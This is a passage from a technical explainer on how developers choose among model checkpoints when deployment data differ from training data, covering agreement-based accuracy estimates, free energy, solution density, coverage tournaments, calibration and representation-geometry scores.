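A developer would have trusted validation accuracy in the first three cases and looked for another rule in the last two. For selection, the method is mainly useful as a warning that validation accuracy may be unreliable. Its simple estimate puts every candidate on the same line, so when the slope is positive, it ranks them exactly as validation accuracy does.

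The refined version can change the order, because it also uses each candidate's own agreement with the others. Write $z$ for an accuracy or agreement after applying $\Phi^{-1}$. For candidates 1 and 2, it sets

$$\frac{z_{T,1} + z_{T,2}}{2} = z_{T,\text{agree}} + a\left(\frac{z_{S,1} + z_{S,2}}{2} - z_{S,\text{agree}}\right)$$

The developer can compute everything on the right-hand side from data they already have. Three or more candidates give enough equations to solve for the unknown accuracies $z_{T,1}$, $z_{T,2}$ and so on.

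Baek and colleagues applied this method to checkpoints saved during single training runs, which is close to the choice many developers face. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. The estimates tracked the rise in accuracy over a run, but neighbouring checkpoints late in training usually differ by much less than these errors. Baek and colleagues didn't report the regret from choosing a checkpoint this way.

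The lines also seem to match only for neural networks. For random forests and several other classical methods, agreement and accuracy had different slopes, so a developer shouldn't include these models in the calculation.

### Agreement between fine-tuned language models

Most of this evidence comes from images. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested the method on language models, including 450 fine-tuning runs of GPT-2 Medium and the 125-million-parameter OPT. The tasks were finding answers in a passage and deciding whether one sentence implies another.

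Runs that start from the same pretrained weights can be too similar for the method to work. When the researchers changed only the order of the training examples, or trained each run on a different subset, the runs agreed too often on the unfamiliar data, and the estimates were poor. Starting each run with different random weights in its final layer worked better. For questions about Amazon reviews, the estimates were off by an average of 6.3% of the true score with different final-layer starting weights, 10.3% with different orders and 16.2% with different subsets.

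Combining several base models also worked. The researchers fine-tuned OPT, GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Llama 2 and two relatives of Llama 2, and all of them lay on the same accuracy line. With this larger group, the error on the Amazon questions fell to 3.6%, compared with 24.4% for the learned confidence threshold. For a model with a true score of 70, an error of 3.6% is about 2.5 points, which is still too large to separate close candidates.

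The method did not reliably predict performance for pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned. The researchers also left long-form answers for future work. Two correct long answers may share few words, so exact agreement is a poor measure for them. The largest models in the study had 7 billion parameters and are small and old by today's standards. The language results therefore give a developer using a current model a reason to try the check, but they don't prove that it works.

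### When the line breaks or slopes the wrong way

Choosing by validation accuracy does the most harm when the line slopes downwards, because candidates that do better on familiar data then do worse in deployment. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such patterns in the tumour images and in four of five other datasets. One was the paper-title task from the previous section, tested on later years. The epoch with the best validation accuracy was clearly different from the one with the best accuracy on later years, and the same trade-off appeared between training methods.

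Earlier studies may have missed these patterns because of the models they compared. For the tumour task, Teney and colleagues retrained the last layer of ten networks for one to ten epochs. Within nearly every network, versions with higher accuracy on the training hospitals did worse at the new one. When the researchers kept only the ten-epoch versions and plotted all the networks together, the negative correlation disappeared. A plot of many separate models is therefore a poor guide for a developer choosing between checkpoints of one run.

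They also found downward patterns in another team's published results on three tests of sentence implication, the task in which BERT models had relied on word overlap. Question answering with milder shifts showed the usual upward pattern.

Wrong labels can also weaken or reverse the relation between validation accuracy and accuracy after the shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images after adding random label errors and an artificial link between region and label. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher validation accuracy went with lower accuracy after the shift. The relation stayed positive, though weaker than with clean labels, for networks that stopped training earlier or were too small to fit every label. Memorizing a wrong label forces a network to use incidental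 details, which may change in deployment. The experiments used only images, but the finding is a reason for caution about making many passes over noisy fine-tuning data.

An upward line across all the data can also hide groups for which the relation doesn't hold, just as the average in the two-group example hid model A's high loss on group 2. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found coherent groups of this kind in standard benchmarks. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that upward lines are common because popular benchmarks lack the harmful changes in shortcuts that they are supposed to test.

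Agreement is least reliable in these cases, because models that share a shortcut make the same mistakes. Two copies of the slow-wave model from the previous section would agree on every test series while both got 90% of them wrong. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a milder form of this in experiments with shortcuts. Accuracy after the shift, plotted against accuracy before it, followed a curve instead of a line. Agreement also followed a curve, but a higher one. A developer might notice the bend and distrust the estimate, but one who missed it would overestimate every candidate's accuracy after the shift.

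### Labelling only the disagreements

Agreement between two candidates also limits how much their accuracies can differ, whatever the shift. If they give the same answer on 99% of deployment inputs, their deployment accuracies differ by at most one percentage point. A developer who picks the worse one therefore loses at most one point of accuracy relative to the other, however many shortcuts the two share.

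When they disagree more often, a few labels on the right inputs can settle the choice. Suppose two finalists disagree on 300 of the new client's 5,000 tickets, or 6%. The other 4,700 can't affect which is more accurate. The developer labels 100 tickets drawn at random from the 300 and finds that the first model is right on 55, the second on 30 and neither on 15. The first model's estimated lead is

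$$0.06 \times \frac{55 - 30}{100} = 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.5. Getting the same precision from tickets drawn at random from the whole set would take about 1,800 labels. For a developer who can afford even 100 labels, this is a better way to choose between close finalists than any of the label-free estimates.

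## Choosing with no data from deployment

A developer who releases a general-purpose model may not know who will use it or for what, and so must choose among the candidates using only data from the training distribution. Developers usually choose by validation loss, but they can also measure other properties using the same models and data. They can test how a checkpoint responds to small changes in its weights, examine the answers to which it assigns the lowest probability instead of averaging over all answers, check whether its confidence matches its accuracy, or study how its internal representations arrange examples. Researchers have proposed selection rules based on each of these.

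### Good weights near a checkpoint

Fine-tuning starts from a checkpoint's weights and often moves them only a short distance. A checkpoint should therefore be easier to adapt if many of the weight settings around it already do well on the new task. Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, measure this with a quantity called free energy. For a checkpoint $w^*$ and a new task with $m$ training examples, it is

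$$F(w^*) = -\ln \int_{B(w^*)} e^{-m K_1(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

Here $B(w^*)$ is a small ball of weight settings around the checkpoint, and $\varphi$ is a prior, which sets in advance how much each setting counts. The divergence $K_1(w)$ is the model's loss on the new task minus the entropy. Settings with a small $K_1$ add the most to the integral, so a checkpoint with many such settings nearby has low free energy, and the rule is to prefer it.

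When $m$ is large, the free energy is approximately

$$F(w^*) \approx m K_1(w_1) + \lambda_1 \ln m$$

where $w_1$ is the best setting in the ball. The number $\lambda_1$, called the local learning coefficient, describes how fast good settings run out as we demand a lower loss. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. Take a model with a single weight. If its loss is $w^2$, the settings with a loss below 0.0001 form an interval 0.02 wide, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. If its loss is $w^4$, the interval is 0.2 wide, and $\lambda$ is 1/4.

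The quantity $\lambda$ is related to flatness but is not the same. The losses $w^2$ and $100w^2$ have the same $\lambda$ despite very different curvature. Curvature affects the free energy only through a term that stays constant as $m$ grows.

### Replacing the new task with pretraining data

The formula above requires data from the new task. Munn and Wei get around this with an inequality that puts pretraining quantities on the right-hand side:

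$$K_1(w_1) + \lambda_1\frac{\ln m}{m} \;\le\; M K_0(w^*) + D + \lambda_0\frac{\ln m}{m}$$

$K_0$ and $\lambda_0$ are the same quantities as before, measured on the pretraining distribution. $D$ measures how much the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The checkpoint is at a local minimum of the pretraining loss, and so is the best setting for pretraining in the ball around it.
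- The learning coefficient on the new task is no larger than on the pretraining data ($\lambda_1 \le \lambda_0$).
- No combination of input and outcome is more than $M$ times as common in the new task as in pretraining, for some finite $M$. If the pretraining images show only horses and the new ones only cars, $M$ is infinite and the inequality is useless.

Since $D$ is the same for every checkpoint, the developer would choose the one with the smallest $M K_0 + \lambda_0 \ln m / m$, which may not be the one with the lowest loss. Suppose checkpoint B's loss is 0.01 higher than A's, but its learning coefficient is lower by 20. With $M = 2$, the developer would choose B for new tasks with up to about 9,100 training examples. $M$ is larger when the new data may differ more from the old, and this gives the loss more weight in the choice. With $M = 20$, the developer would choose B only for tasks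 with up to about 650 examples.

Unlike the Ben-David bound, this one includes a term besides loss that varies between checkpoints, so it can rank them differently than validation loss does. It is still only an upper limit, so the checkpoint with the lowest limit may not perform best.

As stated, the inequality can also fail for a checkpoint that fits the pretraining data imperfectly. Suppose two outcomes are equally common in pretraining, the checkpoint gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and no nearby setting gives the second more than 0.4. In the new task, only the second outcome occurs. Then $M$ is 2, $K_0$ is 0.020 and $D$ is 0.693, so $M K_0 + D$ is 0.734, while the true $K_1$ is $-\ln 0.4$, or 0.916. If $\lambda$ is the same on both sides, its terms cancel and the limit is too low. This can't happen when the checkpoint matches the pretraining distribution exactly, but $K_0$ is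 then zero. If every candidate matches exactly, only $\lambda_0$ distinguishes them.

In practice, Munn and Wei compare checkpoints with about the same pretraining loss, which also removes the need to guess $M$. They take many small, noisy training steps around a checkpoint, with a penalty that keeps the weights close to it, and average the training loss over these steps. This average times $n$, the number of pretraining examples, estimates $nL_0(w^*) + \lambda_0 \ln n$, where $L_0$ is the ordinary pretraining loss. For example, if there are 10,000 examples and the loss is 0.100 at the checkpoint and averages 0.105 around it, $\lambda_0$ is about $10{,}000 \times 0.005 / \ln 10{,}000$, or 5.4.

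### How well free energy predicted fine-tuning

Munn and Wei tested the estimate on ResNet-18, a small image network. They pretrained it to recognize 64 object classes, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum (how much each training step carries over from earlier ones). They then fine-tuned each version for 100 steps on either 20 new classes with 480 training images each or five new classes with five images each. The table gives the correlation between three measurements on the pretrained network and accuracy after fine-tuning. For all three measurements, lower values should predict higher accuracy.

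| Measurement | 20 new classes | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity (how sharply the network's representation changes with its input) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse (how tightly it clusters each class) | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Training loss often settled at nearly the same value regardless of the settings, so it could not have distinguished these candidates. Tests with another architecture and another image dataset gave similar results.

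The evidence is narrower than the correlations suggest. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum lowered free energy and improved transfer, but these settings might have improved transfer for some other reason. Higher learning rates also helped many of the fifty language model variants described earlier, but nobody measured their free energy. Munn and Wei report correlations but not regret, and they didn't test language or forecasting models. They also say that free energy is hard to estimate for models with tens of billions of weights. Their theory connects free energy to accuracy only for Bayesian fine-tuning, a rarely used method that averages predictions over many weight settings.

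Related measures have done poorly on language models. Flatness added little information beyond loss in the fine-tuning runs of O'Neill and colleagues, and gradient measures did not clearly outperform a random measure in the OLMo3 probe tests.

### Solution density

A more direct approach is to change the weights at random and count how often the model gets better. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, call the result solution density. If $s(\theta)$ is a model's score on a task, its density at margin $m$ is

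$$\delta(m) = P\big(s(\theta + \epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ adds independent normal noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Here $m$ is a number of points, not a number of examples. A density of 3% at a margin of five points means that three random changes in 100 raise the score by at least five points.

Gan and Isola found that density rose steadily with size in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For the largest models, they could find useful changes by guessing. Their method, RandOpt, tries thousands of random changes, keeps the 50 or so that perform best on a small training set, and combines the resulting models' answers by vote. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation, although part of the gain came from better-formatted answers.

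Most of the good changes were specialized. Across seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, a change that helped on one task often hurt on others, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. A checkpoint could therefore have a high density of good changes for arithmetic but a low density for the tasks its users need.

Free energy and solution density both describe how common good weights are near a checkpoint. Unlike free energy, density requires a score on a task, so a developer with no deployment data would have to choose substitute tasks. Density also measures improvement over the checkpoint itself, which can make a better checkpoint look worse. Gan and Isola show this with small networks that continue simple curves. A network pretrained on many kinds of curve had nearby settings that continued a straight line well. A network pretrained only on straight lines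 already continued them almost perfectly, so almost no nearby settings improved on it. Ranking the two by density would put the first network ahead, even though the second is better at this task.

Test noise can also be mistaken for density. Suppose a random change leaves a model's true accuracy the same but switches 20% of its answers between right and wrong. On a test of 200 questions, the score would rise by five points or more about 6% of the time, so a checkpoint with unstable answers would appear to have many improvements nearby. Larger tests reduce this problem but make each evaluation take more compute, and scoring 1,000 altered copies of each of 20 checkpoints requires 20,000 evaluations. Fine-tuning each checkpoint once on the substitute task may take less compute and would be a more direct test.

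Gan and Isola compared models of different sizes, which pretraining loss usually ranks well. Their results don't show whether one could use density to choose between two checkpoints of the same size and similar loss.

### Coverage, or which answers a model almost never gives

For tasks with a reliable checker, such as programming or proofs, developers often use best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a model writes many answers and the best one is kept. Reinforcement learning also depends on repeated attempts, because it can only reward right answers that the model sometimes produces. A model used this way has to give every right answer a reasonable chance, even if its first attempt is wrong.

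Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure for this, the coverage profile. If $p_D(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in the pretraining data and $p(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P\left(\frac{p_D(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)} \ge N\right)$$

with $x$ and $y$ drawn from the data. Despite the name, lower is better. $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is the share of answers that the model makes at least 100 times too rare.

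The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can improve while the worst cases get worse. The table shows three checkpoints of an imaginary model on three kinds of problem. Each problem has one right answer, which the data always give, so the entropy is zero and the validation loss per answer equals the divergence.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
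|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, algebra (70% of problems) | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Geometry (20%) | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Statistics (10%) | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| Validation loss | 1.386 | 0.786 | 1.466 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Solved with one attempt | 25.0% | 81.0% | 72.0% |
| Solved within 100 attempts | 100.0% | 91.0% | 81.9% |

Between checkpoints 1 and 2, the loss falls from 1.386 to 0.786 while $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ rises from 0% to 10%. Checkpoint 2 is the better choice for a developer whose users see one answer, but checkpoint 1 is better for a developer who will sample 100 answers and check them, despite its much higher loss.

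A low divergence does guarantee some coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that, for $N$ above about 2.7,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\ln N - 1}$$

For checkpoint 2, this gives a limit of 22%, and the true value is 10%. But the divergence is for the whole answer, so it usually grows with the answer's length. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, which puts the limit above 100% for any realistic number of attempts.

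The divergence can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose an outcome occurs once in 1,000 examples. A training set of 500 examples has a 61% chance of missing it, and a model that copies the observed frequencies would then give it a probability of zero. The model's divergence would be infinite, even though it covers the outcome in 99.9% of examples. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary next-token training can achieve good coverage even when the divergence is large.

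To compare the two measures, they trained models on an artificial task that requires reasoning about graphs, or networks of linked points. They knew the true data distribution, so they could calculate both measures exactly. The divergence kept falling during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted success about equally well when the models had few attempts, but coverage was the better predictor when they had many. Divergence also grew in proportion to sequence length, while coverage at the end of training did not depend on length.

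### A tournament between checkpoints

Outside such experiments, nobody knows $p_D$, so a developer can't calculate the coverage profile. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the candidates with each other. For every pair, the developer counts the share of held-out examples on which a rival gives the recorded answer at least $N$ times the probability that the candidate gives it. Each candidate's result is its worst share against any rival, and the rule picks the candidate with the smallest:

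$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p}\,\max_{p'}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\frac{p'(y_i\mid x_i)}{p(y_i\mid x_i)} \ge N\right]$$

With $N = 100$, the three checkpoints above would give these shares:

| Candidate | Rival: checkpoint 1 | Rival: checkpoint 2 | Rival: checkpoint 3 | Worst share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 10% | | 10% | 10% |
| Checkpoint 3 | 20% | 20% | | 20% |

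Validation loss would have selected checkpoint 2, but on statistics the other two checkpoints give the right answer 250 and 900 times the probability that checkpoint 2 does. Checkpoint 1 is the best choice by this comparison, because neither of the others gives the right answer more than 3.6 times checkpoint 1's probability on any problem.

The worst shares equal the true values of $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ here only because wherever one checkpoint fails, another does well. If all three checkpoints assigned a probability of 0.001 to the right answer in statistics, the tournament would not reveal the problem.

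The tournament comes with a guarantee. Let $p^*$ be the candidate with the best coverage, and let $a$ be a number between 0 and 1. The argument has three steps:

1. A rival can beat $p^*$ by a factor of $N$ on an answer only if $p^*$ makes the answer at least $N^a$ times too rare, or the rival makes it at least $N^{1-a}$ times too common. The ratio of the rival's probability to the true one averages at most 1 over the data, so the rival can do this on at most a share $1/N^{1-a}$ of answers.
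2. The winner's worst share is no larger than that of $p^*$, so $p^*$ can't beat the winner by a factor of $N$ on more answers than this.
3. If the winner makes an answer $N^{1+a}$ times too rare, either $p^*$ beats it there by a factor of $N$ or $p^*$ itself makes the answer $N^a$ times too rare.

With $K$ candidates and $n$ held-out examples, it follows that, with probability at least $1-\eta$ and leaving out constant factors,

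$$\mathrm{Cov}_{N^{1+a}}(\hat{p}) \lesssim \mathrm{Cov}_{N^{a}}(p^*) + \frac{1}{N^{1-a}} + \frac{\ln(K/\eta)}{n}$$

The last term is only 0.6% for 20 candidates, 1,000 examples and $\eta = 0.05$, but the rest of the guarantee is loose. With $N = 10{,}000$ and $a = 1/2$, it compares answers whose probability the winner underestimates by a factor of a million with answers whose probability the best candidate underestimates by a factor of 100. Chen and colleagues also describe a version that removes the middle term by penalizing a rival that gives the candidate's own generated answers higher probability than the candidate does. This version requires sampling from every candidate, and its guarantee applies only if some candidate is close to the true probabilities on every answer.

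In the graph task, the tournament chose checkpoints that solved more problems within $N$ attempts than the checkpoint with the lowest divergence did. This is only one artificial task, and the theory has not yet been tested on checkpoints of a large language model. Long answers may make the method less informative there. Over 1,000 tokens, a factor of 100 in probability is a tiny difference in average loss, so two similar checkpoints could each beat the other by that factor on many examples. The worst shares would then be weak evidence of which answers are out of reach.

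The method also assumes that the pretraining data already cover the task. If 10% of the data's answers are right, a model that fails to cover 1% of all the answers could be missing as many as 10% of the right ones. If the data contain no right answers, covering the data well does not guarantee that the model can produce one. The main analysis also assumes that prompts in deployment follow the same distribution as prompts in training. The tournament therefore applies when people change how they use a model, from single answers to repeated attempts or reinforcement learning. It does not protect against new kinds of prompt unless the developer also assumes a limit on how different they are.

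### Calibration among checkpoints of similar accuracy

Late in training, several checkpoints often have almost the same validation accuracy, and something else has to break the tie. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* uses the quality of their probabilities, including their calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy. To measure calibration error, one groups answers by confidence and compares the average confidence $c_b$ in each group with the share of right answers $r_b$. The paper's main version averages the squared gaps:

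$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,(r_b - c_b)^2$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, although the groups overlap slightly so that no answer sits on a hard boundary. The class-wise version, which the selection rule uses, does the same for the probability of each class, including classes the model did not choose.

The rule first keeps every checkpoint whose accuracy on the training domains is within 0.5 percentage points of the best. It then rescales log loss and class-wise calibration error to run from 0 to 1 among those checkpoints, and picks the one whose larger value is smallest. An example with four checkpoints:

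| Training step | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error | Rescaled loss | Rescaled error | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 84.2% | 0.48 | 0.020 | | | excluded |
| 3,000 | 84.6% | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4,000 | 84.8% | 0.52 | 0.022 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 | 85.0% | 0.60 | 0.030 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training-domain validation would choose step 5,000, and the new rule chooses step 4,000.

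The researchers developed the rule on the PACS images and tested it on 360 training runs from Office-Home and Terra Incognita, two other image collections from the section on held-out domains. Each run had 51 checkpoints and one hidden domain. Compared with choosing by training-domain accuracy, the rule lowered log loss on the hidden domain by 0.030 on average (95% interval 0.012 to 0.048) and reduced both kinds of calibration error. Accuracy rose by 0.21 percentage points (interval −0.06 to 0.50), which could be due to chance.

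Over all 540 runs, including those on PACS, the new choice was less accurate on the hidden domain in 118, and by at least one point in 76 of those. Staying within half a point on the training domains doesn't limit how much accuracy the new choice can lose on other domains.

The accuracy filter is essential. When the researchers chose by class-wise calibration error alone on Office-Home, they selected the checkpoint from before fine-tuning in 96% of runs, with an average accuracy of 1.9%. A model with near-zero accuracy is well calibrated if its confidence is equally low. Combining two measures mattered less, because ranking by log loss alone among the checkpoints that passed the filter gave results indistinguishable from the full rule's in these experiments.

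Among the near-best checkpoints kept by the filter, accuracy on the training domains barely predicted accuracy on the hidden domain. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.05 on Office-Home, 0.14 on PACS and 0.07 on Terra Incognita. For the combined reliability score, the correlation between training and hidden domains was 0.51 on Office-Home, but only 0.09 and 0.11 on the other two collections. A developer therefore loses little by using a criterion other than accuracy to choose among these checkpoints, though the reliability score is not dependable everywhere.

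Simpler methods may do as well as the new rule. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a single number, fitted on validation data, which changes its confidence but not its answers. After the researchers applied it to both checkpoints, the one with the best training-domain accuracy had a slightly lower log loss (1.950) than the one the new rule picked (1.969). In a separate set of Office-Home runs, averaging checkpoints gave 62.6% accuracy on the hidden domain, compared with 61.0% for the new rule and 60.9% for ordinary selection. Averaging worked only when the researchers then recomputed some of the network's internal statistics, and accuracy was 48.4% without that step.

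All of these experiments used image classifiers. The rule could in principle apply to a language model that classifies text, but the study provides no evidence that it would help there.

### The geometry of representations

Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026), in *TopoGeoScore*, look at how a checkpoint arranges examples internally. They take 100 validation examples from each class and link two examples of the same class if each is among the other's ten nearest neighbours in the network's final representation. This gives one graph per class, and they measure three properties of it:

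- **Global complexity.** This is the sum of the logarithms of the positive eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which examples are linked and how strongly. It depends on how many different ways the links can connect all the examples, and lower values are supposed to indicate a simpler, more coherent class.
- **Local regularity.** The curvature of a link is positive if the neighbourhoods of its two ends are closer together than the ends themselves. Higher average curvature counts as better.
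- **Topological defects.** These are loops and disconnected pieces, and fewer is better.

The score is a weighted sum of these measurements and of how far the first two disagree, and lower scores are better. To set the weights without deployment data, the researchers distort the validation representations. They choose weights so that harmless changes, such as rotating all the points together, barely affect the score, while destructive ones, such as shuffling the labels, raise it.

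On 21 checkpoints from one run of a small image network, the score had a rank correlation of −0.945 with accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and picked the best checkpoint. On corrupted images, the accuracy of its choice was within 0.42 percentage points of the best at all five severity levels. Global complexity alone led to the same choices, so the other measurements improved only the ranking.

Hazratian and colleagues test their score against other geometric scores, but not against validation accuracy or the last checkpoint, which a developer would otherwise use, so the size of any gain is unknown. A high correlation over a whole run is also easy to get, because accuracy usually rises during training and will correlate with anything else that changes steadily. The paper demonstrates this on a network that classifies scientific papers and has to work on papers from later years. One topological measure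 had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on those later papers, but −0.29 after the researchers controlled for training time and validation accuracy. Another fell from 0.94 to 0.37, so some information may remain, but much less than the uncontrolled correlations suggest.

Another of the paper's results probably comes from a mistake in how it compares accuracies. When the researchers left out the training objective that keeps the score stable under harmless changes, the selected checkpoint's accuracy on corrupted images fell from 92.5% to 70.5%, although the rank correlation hardly moved. These two figures exactly match the accuracy of the full score's choice under the mildest and the most severe corruption. The score never uses the corrupted images, so both versions may well have chosen the same checkpoint, with its accuracy measured at different levels of corruption.

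Hazratian and colleagues tested the geometric measures on five language models fine-tuned on MNLI, the sentence-implication dataset. They then evaluated the models on HANS, a dataset designed to detect models that rely on word overlap. Many of the measures correlated strongly with accuracy on MNLI, but their relation to accuracy on HANS was weaker and sometimes inconsistent. These measures also correlated strongly with the gap between the two accuracies, at about −0.9. But a developer can't choose a model by its small gap alone, because a model that does badly on both tests also has one. With five models and dozens of measures, some strong correlations would also appear by chance.

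### Two models and two deployments

Every rule in this section can fail, because the training distribution doesn't determine what deployment will be like. Suppose two models read dates from invoices and are equally accurate except on ambiguous dates such as 03/04/2026, which model A reads as 3 April and model B as 4 March. Half the training invoices come from Britain and half from the United States, so the two models have the same validation accuracy. In deployment, 20% of invoices have an ambiguous date, and both models read the rest correctly.

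| | British client | American client |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of model A | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy of model B | 80% | 100% |

A rule that uses only the models and the training data gets the same inputs in both cases, so it must make the same choice. If it chooses A, its regret is 0 for the British client and 20 percentage points for the American one. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. A rule that picks A with probability $q$ has an expected regret of $20(1-q)$ points for the British client and $20q$ for the American one, and at least one of these is 10 or more.

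The proof from *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, described in the section on held-out domains, extends this to any two models that disagree on some input. One model may still be better in every likely deployment, and a selection rule can work well if the shift is the kind it assumes. But neither a larger validation set nor more elaborate measurements of the weights could show which country the next client is in. One ambiguous invoice from that client, with its date confirmed, would be enough to choose correctly.
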